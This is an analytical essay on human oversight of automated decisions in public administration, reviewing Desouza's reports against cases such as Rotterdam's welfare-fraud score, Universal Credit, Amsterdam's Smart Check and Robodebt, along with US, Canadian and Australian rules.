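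Experiments have since filled some of the gap. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, on automation bias (following incorrect algorithmic advice) and algorithm aversion (failing to follow correct advice). Among the public, 143 people (9.0 percent) followed incorrect advice, compared with 20 cadets (3.9 percent). In both groups, rejecting correct advice was significantly more common than accepting incorrect advice, and whatever made the cadets better at resisting bad advice did not seem to make them more willing to take good advice. Either mistake can hurt a claimant, because an official might accept a wrong refusal or overrule a correct approval.

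Unlike the experiment with cadets, *‘Just like I thought’* tested public officials on something close to their own work. Researchers gave Dutch police officers a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. In a 2 × 2 design, they varied whether the recommendation matched the officers' professional intuition and whether it came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed the advice that matched their intuition, and explanations made no difference to their trust.

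This both helps and hinders human review. Officials who don't follow software blindly can catch some of its errors. But if the software has the same bias as the official, perhaps because it learned from past officials' decisions, the official will see a bad recommendation as confirmation. A fairer system would not help much either, since officials could ignore any recommendations they disagreed with. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recounts an experiment by Green and Chen (2019) in which participants decided pretrial cases with or without a risk score. In some conditions the score widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

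The sizes of these effects probably differ between offices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. The finding on accountability gives some indirect support to Desouza's insistence on assigning responsibility. An agency could test its own reviewers by putting files with known errors into their queue and counting how many they catch.

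### Overseeing AI agents

AI agents, which carry out a series of actions on their own, are harder to oversee than the systems Desouza had in mind. A person can be in the loop, approving each decision; on the loop, watching and stepping in when something looks wrong; or over the loop, setting goals and reviewing overall results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that all three arrangements assume software that classifies a case and hands the result to a human. An agent in a benefit office might request bank records, update a file and send the claimant a letter before an official has seen anything.

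Approving every action soon becomes impractical. Suppose the agent takes 30 actions on each of 200 cases a day. At 20 seconds each, the 6,000 approvals would take more than 33 hours of staff time, and the reviewers would probably stop reading. Reviewing only overall results saves time, but the agency discovers harm to individuals late. A sensible compromise is to require approval for actions that are hard to undo, such as stopping a payment, and to let the agent take other actions without it.

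Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes rules that would fit this approach, though he wrote them for all general-purpose AI. An agency would classify each use partly by how reversible its errors are. It would decide in advance which incidents or new capabilities should trigger closer human oversight or suspension, and every three or six months it would review changes in how much the system does by itself. Officials would be able to override the system, and the agency could not shift its responsibility to a vendor. Xavier acknowledges that he has not tested the framework. For an agency using agents, the regular review may be the most useful part, because a tool that began as an adviser can gradually gain permission to act.

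### What federal agencies have to do

In 2021 Desouza wrote that there was "no guiding policy" on AI in the US public sector, and that agencies had to write their own or borrow from abroad. This was an overstatement, because an executive order of December 2020 had given civilian federal agencies principles for using AI and required them to keep inventories of their systems. However, the order contained few specific safeguards and did not bind states or cities.

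The federal rules are now much more detailed. The April 2025 policy on "high-impact" AI that the OECD describes is memorandum M-25-21 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, which replaced a 2024 Biden-era policy. Its strictest requirements apply to systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. They must also seek feedback from users and the public, and offer people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver, for example because compliance would seriously obstruct critical operations. A December 2025 memorandum added contract requirements on truthfulness and ideological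 neutrality for the large language models that agencies buy.

M-25-21 also uses Desouza's vocabulary. It requires the larger agencies to publish a strategy for assessing and improving their AI maturity, and it urges them to remove barriers to innovation. But its safeguards depend on what a system does, regardless of the agency's maturity. An agency whose first AI project decides disability claims has to meet every requirement for that project, while in Desouza's model accountability could still be uneven when the first systems go into use. The memorandum's rule is better for claimants, who gain nothing from an agency's plans to improve later. The waiver is its weak point, since the official who grants it works for the agency that wants to use the system.

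### Canada's questionnaire

Among foreign models, Desouza singles out Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that scores an automated system's risk and sets safeguards to match. He reports that other governments were considering it, with Germany and Mexico showing particularly strong interest. Canada released it as open-source software, so others can adapt it.

The assessment accompanies a directive on automated decisions that Canada issued in 2019. An agency answers questions on topics such as the decision, the data and the people affected, and the answers produce a raw impact score as a percentage of the maximum. The agency also answers questions about what it has done to reduce the risk. If these measures earn at least 80 percent of the available points, the tool takes 15 percent off the raw score. The final score places the system at one of four levels, with boundaries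 at 25, 50 and 75 percent. Under the 2019 directive, software could make decisions at levels I and II without direct human involvement, but a human had to make the final decision at levels III and IV.

A system with a raw score of 55 percent would be at level III. With enough points for its precautions, it would drop to level II, and the agency would no longer need a human to make the final decision. Some of those precautions, such as consulting experts and documenting data, may well improve the system, but they don't replace an official who can look at an unusual case. The agency also answers the questions itself. The directive partly makes up for this by requiring the agency to publish the results, so that outsiders can compare its answers with what the system does.

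## From 2023: What citizens are owed when automated decisions fail

Canada's directive helps outsiders check a system, but a person the software has wrongly refused also needs a way to get the decision changed. *Pathways to Trusted Progress with Artificial Intelligence* (Desouza and Dawson, 2023) gives this need more attention than Desouza's earlier reports did. Desouza and Dawson wrote it after a workshop that the IBM Center for The Business of Government held for senior Australian officials in Canberra on 11 May 2023. The Center released the report on 28 July, with a foreword co-signed by an IBM Australia vice president, and DeSouza and Dawson (2024) reprinted part of it in the Center's magazine.

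The officials raised five themes. They saw AI as simply a tool for providing services and did not want government to get "techno dazzled" by it. They thought citizens hold government to a higher standard than companies, so agencies must be able to explain their systems. They wanted common standards from the highest level of government, and governance that covers the people and processes behind a system as well as the technology. They also wanted separate guidelines for fully autonomous, semiautonomous and augmented AI, with more human oversight as the default for now. These are officials' impressions of what citizens expect, since the workshop was for senior executives.

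The six recommendations are the authors' own and match the themes only loosely. None covers common standards across government. One deals in detail with contestability, meaning citizens' ability to challenge a system's design, data or decisions, although the officials had spoken only of feedback.

### Rotterdam's welfare score

Desouza and Dawson illustrate the risks with three failures, including COMPAS and a score that Rotterdam used to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. They write that the city used the score for three years, until a Dutch court ordered an immediate halt because the score violated human rights.

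The ruling they cite concerned a different system. In The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judges struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a national instrument that linked data from several public bodies to detect benefit and tax fraud. They held that its use was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify the intrusion into private life. The judgment lists five SyRI projects for the years after 2015, two of which covered neighbourhoods in Rotterdam, and this may explain the mix-up.

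Rotterdam gave up its own score after criticism from the city's audit office. Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie*, from 2021, concluded that citizens could not see what part the algorithm had played in their selection. It also warned that stand-in variables such as low literacy could bias the results, and that the city had done too little to prevent this. The city paused the score in 2021, according to WIRED, or at the beginning of 2022, according to *Re-examining benefit recipients*, its entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register. According to the entry, the city then abandoned an improved version because it could not rule out bias.

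More is known about this score than about almost any other of its kind because the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model, its code and, through a mistake by the city, its training data. The model had 500 decision trees. Each tree sorted people using up to nine questions about their characteristics and was trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. The model combined the trees' results into a score between 0 and 1. Its 315 inputs included age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance. Each year the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers among some 30,000 recipients.

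To find out what raised a score, the journalists made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and compared the scores. They repeated this for other characteristics. The model rated women, young people, parents and people with poor Dutch as more suspicious. The journalists had no data on how often each group broke the rules, so they could not compare the model's error rates between groups as ProPublica had done with COMPAS.

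The city's own evaluation found the model only 50 percent better than choosing people at random. If 20 of every 100 random investigations uncovered a problem, using the model would raise that to 30, and the other 70 people would go through an investigation that found no problem. Even the cases the city labelled "fraud" included honest mistakes.

Desouza and Dawson recommend erring on the side of more human involvement, but Rotterdam already had a good deal of it. The city used the score only to select people for investigation, and an employee decided whether each person's benefits were lawful. In Desouza's terms, this was augmented AI. Staff had also supplied some of the subjective judgements used to train the model. The employee's decision could prevent a wrongful loss of benefits, but it came too late to prevent a wrongful investigation, which could itself be harmful. Some investigations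 involved home visits in which officials reportedly counted toothbrushes.

### Universal Credit's missing exception

The third failure concerns Universal Credit, Britain's main welfare benefit for people who are out of work or on low pay. Desouza and Dawson blame "an overlooked programming error in the AI" for underpaying people who received wages several times a month. But the court cases suggest the cause was the rules the software followed.

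The claimants in the Court of Appeal case *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) were single mothers with monthly salaries. One of them, Danielle Johnson, earned £472 a month working in a school canteen, paid on the last working day of the month. Universal Credit counts the pay a person receives in each monthly assessment period. When the last day of the month fell on a weekend, her employer paid her early, so one period included two salaries and the next none.

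This made her income erratic and also cost her money. At 2020 rates, a claimant in her position could earn £292 in each period before losing any benefit, and then lost 63 pence for every further pound. Over two normal months, the deductions would be 2 × 0.63 × (£472 − £292), or about £227. With both salaries in one period, the deduction would be 0.63 × (£944 − £292), or about £411. The £184 difference is 63 percent of the £292 allowance, which she could not use in the month without pay.

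The court held that the department had read its regulation correctly, but that the government had acted unlawfully by refusing to make an exception for a predictable problem that might affect 85,000 claimants. Officials argued that automation needed simple inputs and that a fix would cost at least £7.35 million, but the judges did not accept that the program could not be modified to recognise an early payday. In October 2020 a minister at the Department for Work and Pensions introduced regulations that let the department move such a payment into another period. In *Fatally upsetting the computer*, Meers attributes the problem to the design of the computer system. That fits the judgment, because the government had written the regulation with automation in mind.

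A later case, the Court of Appeal's *Pantellerisco & Ors v The Secretary of State for Work And Pensions* (2021), involved someone more like the workers whom Desouza and Dawson describe. The claimant was a carer whose employer paid her every four weeks, so in eleven periods out of twelve her pay fell below the monthly threshold for exemption from a cap on benefits. She lost about £490 each time. The government had chosen calendar months deliberately. A High Court judge found the result irrational, but the Court of Appeal reversed his decision.

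An audit for faulty code would have found nothing wrong in either case. Individual remedies also failed. One of Johnson's fellow claimants closed her claim and opened another but got the same assessment dates, and two others asked their employers to change their payday and were refused. The women got the rule changed only through a court case that lasted more than two years.

### Which uses citizens accept

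Desouza and Dawson base much of their advice about human involvement on a table of citizens' willingness to accept AI. "Specific" services, such as a camping permit, are those that a citizen requests and that affect few people. "General" services, such as a broad health programme, reach most people without a request.

| Type of AI | Specific service | General service |
|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | Highly unwilling | Somewhat willing |
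| Semiautonomous | Somewhat willing | Highly willing |
| Augmented | Highly willing | Highly willing |

Desouza and Dawson write that citizens accept only augmented AI for specific services, but the table beside that text also lists people as "somewhat willing" to accept semiautonomous AI. The categories are also loose. Desouza and Dawson count a traffic ticket as a specific service, though nobody requests one, and a fraud investigation would raise the same problem.

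The table draws on Gesk and Leyer's *Artificial intelligence in public services* (2022). In their policy-capturing experiments, 329 participants judged six scenarios so that the researchers could infer which features influenced their judgments. Participants preferred AI to humans for general services, but specific services were "still a human domain". The OECD's *AI in public service design and delivery* suggests that this is because general services are more abstract and people are less aware of using them. If so, people may accept AI in general services partly because they pay little attention to them, which is a weak basis for removing human checks.

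Other experiments suggest that people care at least as much about how well a system works. In *Citizens' acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in public services* (2023), Horvath, James and colleagues asked people in Britain about systems for processing visas and parking permits. Participants preferred some human involvement, but accuracy and cost mattered more, and an appeals system also raised acceptance. In *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024), Americans chose between a public servant who would decide a welfare claim in eight weeks and an AI program that was faster but wrongly rejected more people. On average, they would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved. Welfare claimants were warier of the AI than non-claimants were, so an agency that relies on average public opinion could impose a trade-off on the people least willing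 to accept it.

### Justifying and explaining a system

In their recommendation on collaboration, Desouza and Dawson allow full autonomy for general services, such as sending out property valuation notices. For specific services, such as waiving a building rule for one property, they want a person to make the final decision, partly because they expect citizens to resist less if humans remain involved. An agency could reassure citizens this way even if its reviewers rarely caught a mistake.

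Justifiability is more demanding, because it requires an agency to make a public case for why it needs an AI system, what value the system will bring to society and how far humans will be involved. Desouza and Dawson compare it to a business case written for citizens, and point to Canada's impact assessment as a tool for understanding the risks. Rotterdam would have struggled to make such a case because, according to its audit office, the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms performed better than older methods.

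Explainability concerns how the system reached a result. Desouza and Dawson concede that complex models are difficult to explain. At a minimum, they want an agency to say what data trained the algorithm, why the algorithm suits its purpose and how the agency maintains it. An agency that cannot do this should reconsider or cancel the system. Agencies should also revisit the explanation as the system learns from new data.

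This gives agencies a clear reason to reject a system, but the minimum is too low for a person who wants to appeal. Rotterdam could have described its system's training data and purpose, and how it was rebuilt each year, without telling anyone why they had a high score. To contest a decision, a person needs to know which facts counted against them and whether those facts were correct. SyRI was worse in this respect because the authorities told people about a risk report only if they asked.

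### Contesting a system before and after launch

Desouza and Dawson want citizens to have a say well before a system makes its first decision. They compare this to property development, where a developer has to publicise a project and give residents time to respond. They think citizens should be able to challenge the choice of data during design, ask for evidence that the data suit the purpose and inspect figures on the algorithm's performance. After deployment, citizens should have a right to question decisions and an easy way to get them corrected or receive compensation. In the report, Desouza and Dawson do not set a deadline for a reply, and they do not say whether an agency should suspend a penalty during an appeal or who should pay for a mistake.

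People can't contest a system unless they know it exists. Desouza and Dawson cite the algorithm registers that Amsterdam and Helsinki created in 2020. Each entry describes an algorithm's training data, how it works, how staff use its predictions and how the city checked it for bias and risk. It also names the responsible official and lets citizens send comments.

Rotterdam's entry in the Dutch national register shows how much a register depends on the quality of its information. According to the entry, the welfare algorithm did not process data that could directly lead to discrimination, "such as nationality, age or health status". But Lighthouse Reports found age among the inputs to the 2020 model. The city rebuilt the model every year, so the entry may describe a later version, and the English text is a machine translation. Even so, a recipient who relied on the entry could have drawn the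 wrong conclusion about the model that scored them. The city also left the field for an impact assessment blank. Somebody has to check a register's entries against the systems themselves, and people cannot learn from a register whether an algorithm selected them.

Some critics think most such checks come too late. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that human review cannot hold a system to account if the system runs continuously and sets some of its own intermediate goals. He imagines a city platform that coordinates traffic, energy and policing. It sends more patrols to places with more recorded incidents, which creates the same kind of loop as a fraud detector trained on past investigations. Each step looks reasonable, but by the time residents complain, no official can fully explain how the platform weighed one aim against another.

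Desouza and Dawson's proposal partly meets this objection, because residents could dispute the platform's aims and data before it started. But early consultation would not cover goals the platform set later. For those, Santoro proposes limits on what a system may optimise and what data it may use, and thresholds at which a human steps in or the system pauses. Suppliers would have to show their product contains these limits before winning a contract. The two approaches work well together because citizens could help decide the limits and the agency could write them into the contract.

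### Incident databases and stable mistakes

In 2017, Desouza and his co-authors asked how agencies could get early warning of a failing system. The most concrete answer in his work is the 2023 report's proposal for a public database where citizens and staff log incidents. The database would automatically notify the system's administrators and senior officials, and the person who reported the problem would get a response. Each record would include at least the system involved, a description of the problem, ways to tell why the AI is wrong, and the dates of the last audit and update.

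This would provide a way to collect scattered cases, which the 2018 recommendations lacked. Universal Credit claimants across the country could have reported the same missing allowance, and the pattern would have been visible without a lawsuit. It would have worked less well in Rotterdam, where people could not tell that an algorithm had selected them. The proposed records also lack a field for what the agency did to correct the mistake. Adding one would let the public see how long corrections take. An agency would have to remove personal details before publishing, because complaints about benefits often reveal a person's health or debts.

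The last recommendation is stability, meaning that an algorithm should respond consistently over time and across cases, including when its users differ in digital skills. If conditions change, its performance should decline gradually, and the decline should prompt staff to audit and repair it. This is a sensible way to detect a model that has drifted. However, Desouza and Dawson also describe a stable algorithm as "fair and unbiased", which does not follow. Universal Credit's software, for example, made the same error with every early payday.

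### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam later tried to build a welfare-fraud model, called Smart Check, with many of these safeguards. The system assessed new welfare applications and flagged some for investigation. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported on the project in 2025, after the city had disclosed several versions of the model and data on its results. The city followed recommended practice for responsible AI and spent heavily on the project. It chose a model that people can interpret, tested it for bias and consulted a council that included welfare recipients, who came to oppose the system.

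An early version wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants. The developers reweighted the training data to correct this, but in a pilot on real applications, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The city concluded that the system was still neither fair nor effective, and dropped it.

The Amsterdam case suggests that a careful process may not produce a fair system. It also shows the limits of consultation, because the city ran the pilot despite the council's objections. But the safeguards protected most applicants, because Amsterdam measured the results on a limited number of cases and stopped, whereas Rotterdam used its score for about four years. Desouza and Dawson tell agencies to reconsider a system they cannot explain. Amsterdam could explain its model reasonably well and still had good reason to cancel it, so agencies also need to decide in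 advance what results would make them stop.

### Robodebt and Australia's rules

Desouza and Dawson do not discuss Robodebt, Australia's unlawful automated debt scheme. The omission is surprising in a report based on a workshop of Australian officials, especially one published three weeks after a Royal Commission released its findings on the scheme. Robodebt used simple arithmetic rather than AI, but so did the part of Universal Credit that went wrong.

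From 2015 to 2019, the government compared the income that welfare recipients reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the figures differed and the recipient did not explain why, it often spread the annual income evenly across the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging would assign them A$1,000 in every fortnight, so they would seem to have concealed A$13,000 while on benefits. In such cases, the government demanded repayment, and the recipient had to prove that the debt was wrong.

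The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that, before the scheme began, officials had received advice that it would need a change in the law. Robodebt supports Desouza and Dawson's presumption of human involvement better than Rotterdam does. Staff had previously looked into such discrepancies themselves, often by asking employers for records, and the scheme removed much of that work.

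It also shows why a right of appeal is not enough. From 2017, some tribunal members rejected debts based on averaging, but the department neither challenged those rulings in court nor stopped the practice, so each successful appeal helped only the person who brought it. Many victims received compensation only through a class action, which the government settled in 2020 before agreeing to a further A$475 million in 2025.

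The Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear path to review and plain-language explanations on agencies' websites. It also wanted independent experts to have access to the rules and algorithms, and a public body to have the power to audit them. These proposals overlap with Desouza and Dawson's, but an outside auditor could act on a pattern of wrongful decisions even if the agency ignored it.

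Australia has since tightened its rules. A federal policy that took effect in September 2024 requires agencies to name an official accountable for AI and to publish a statement on how they use it. A second version, in force since December 2025, adds impact assessments and internal registers for certain uses. From 10 December 2026, amendments to the Privacy Act will require agencies and many companies to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs. The amendments do not give people a right to have a human reconsider those decisions. A welfare recipient who wants a decision changed must rely on the ordinary system of reviews and appeals, as Robodebt's victims did.
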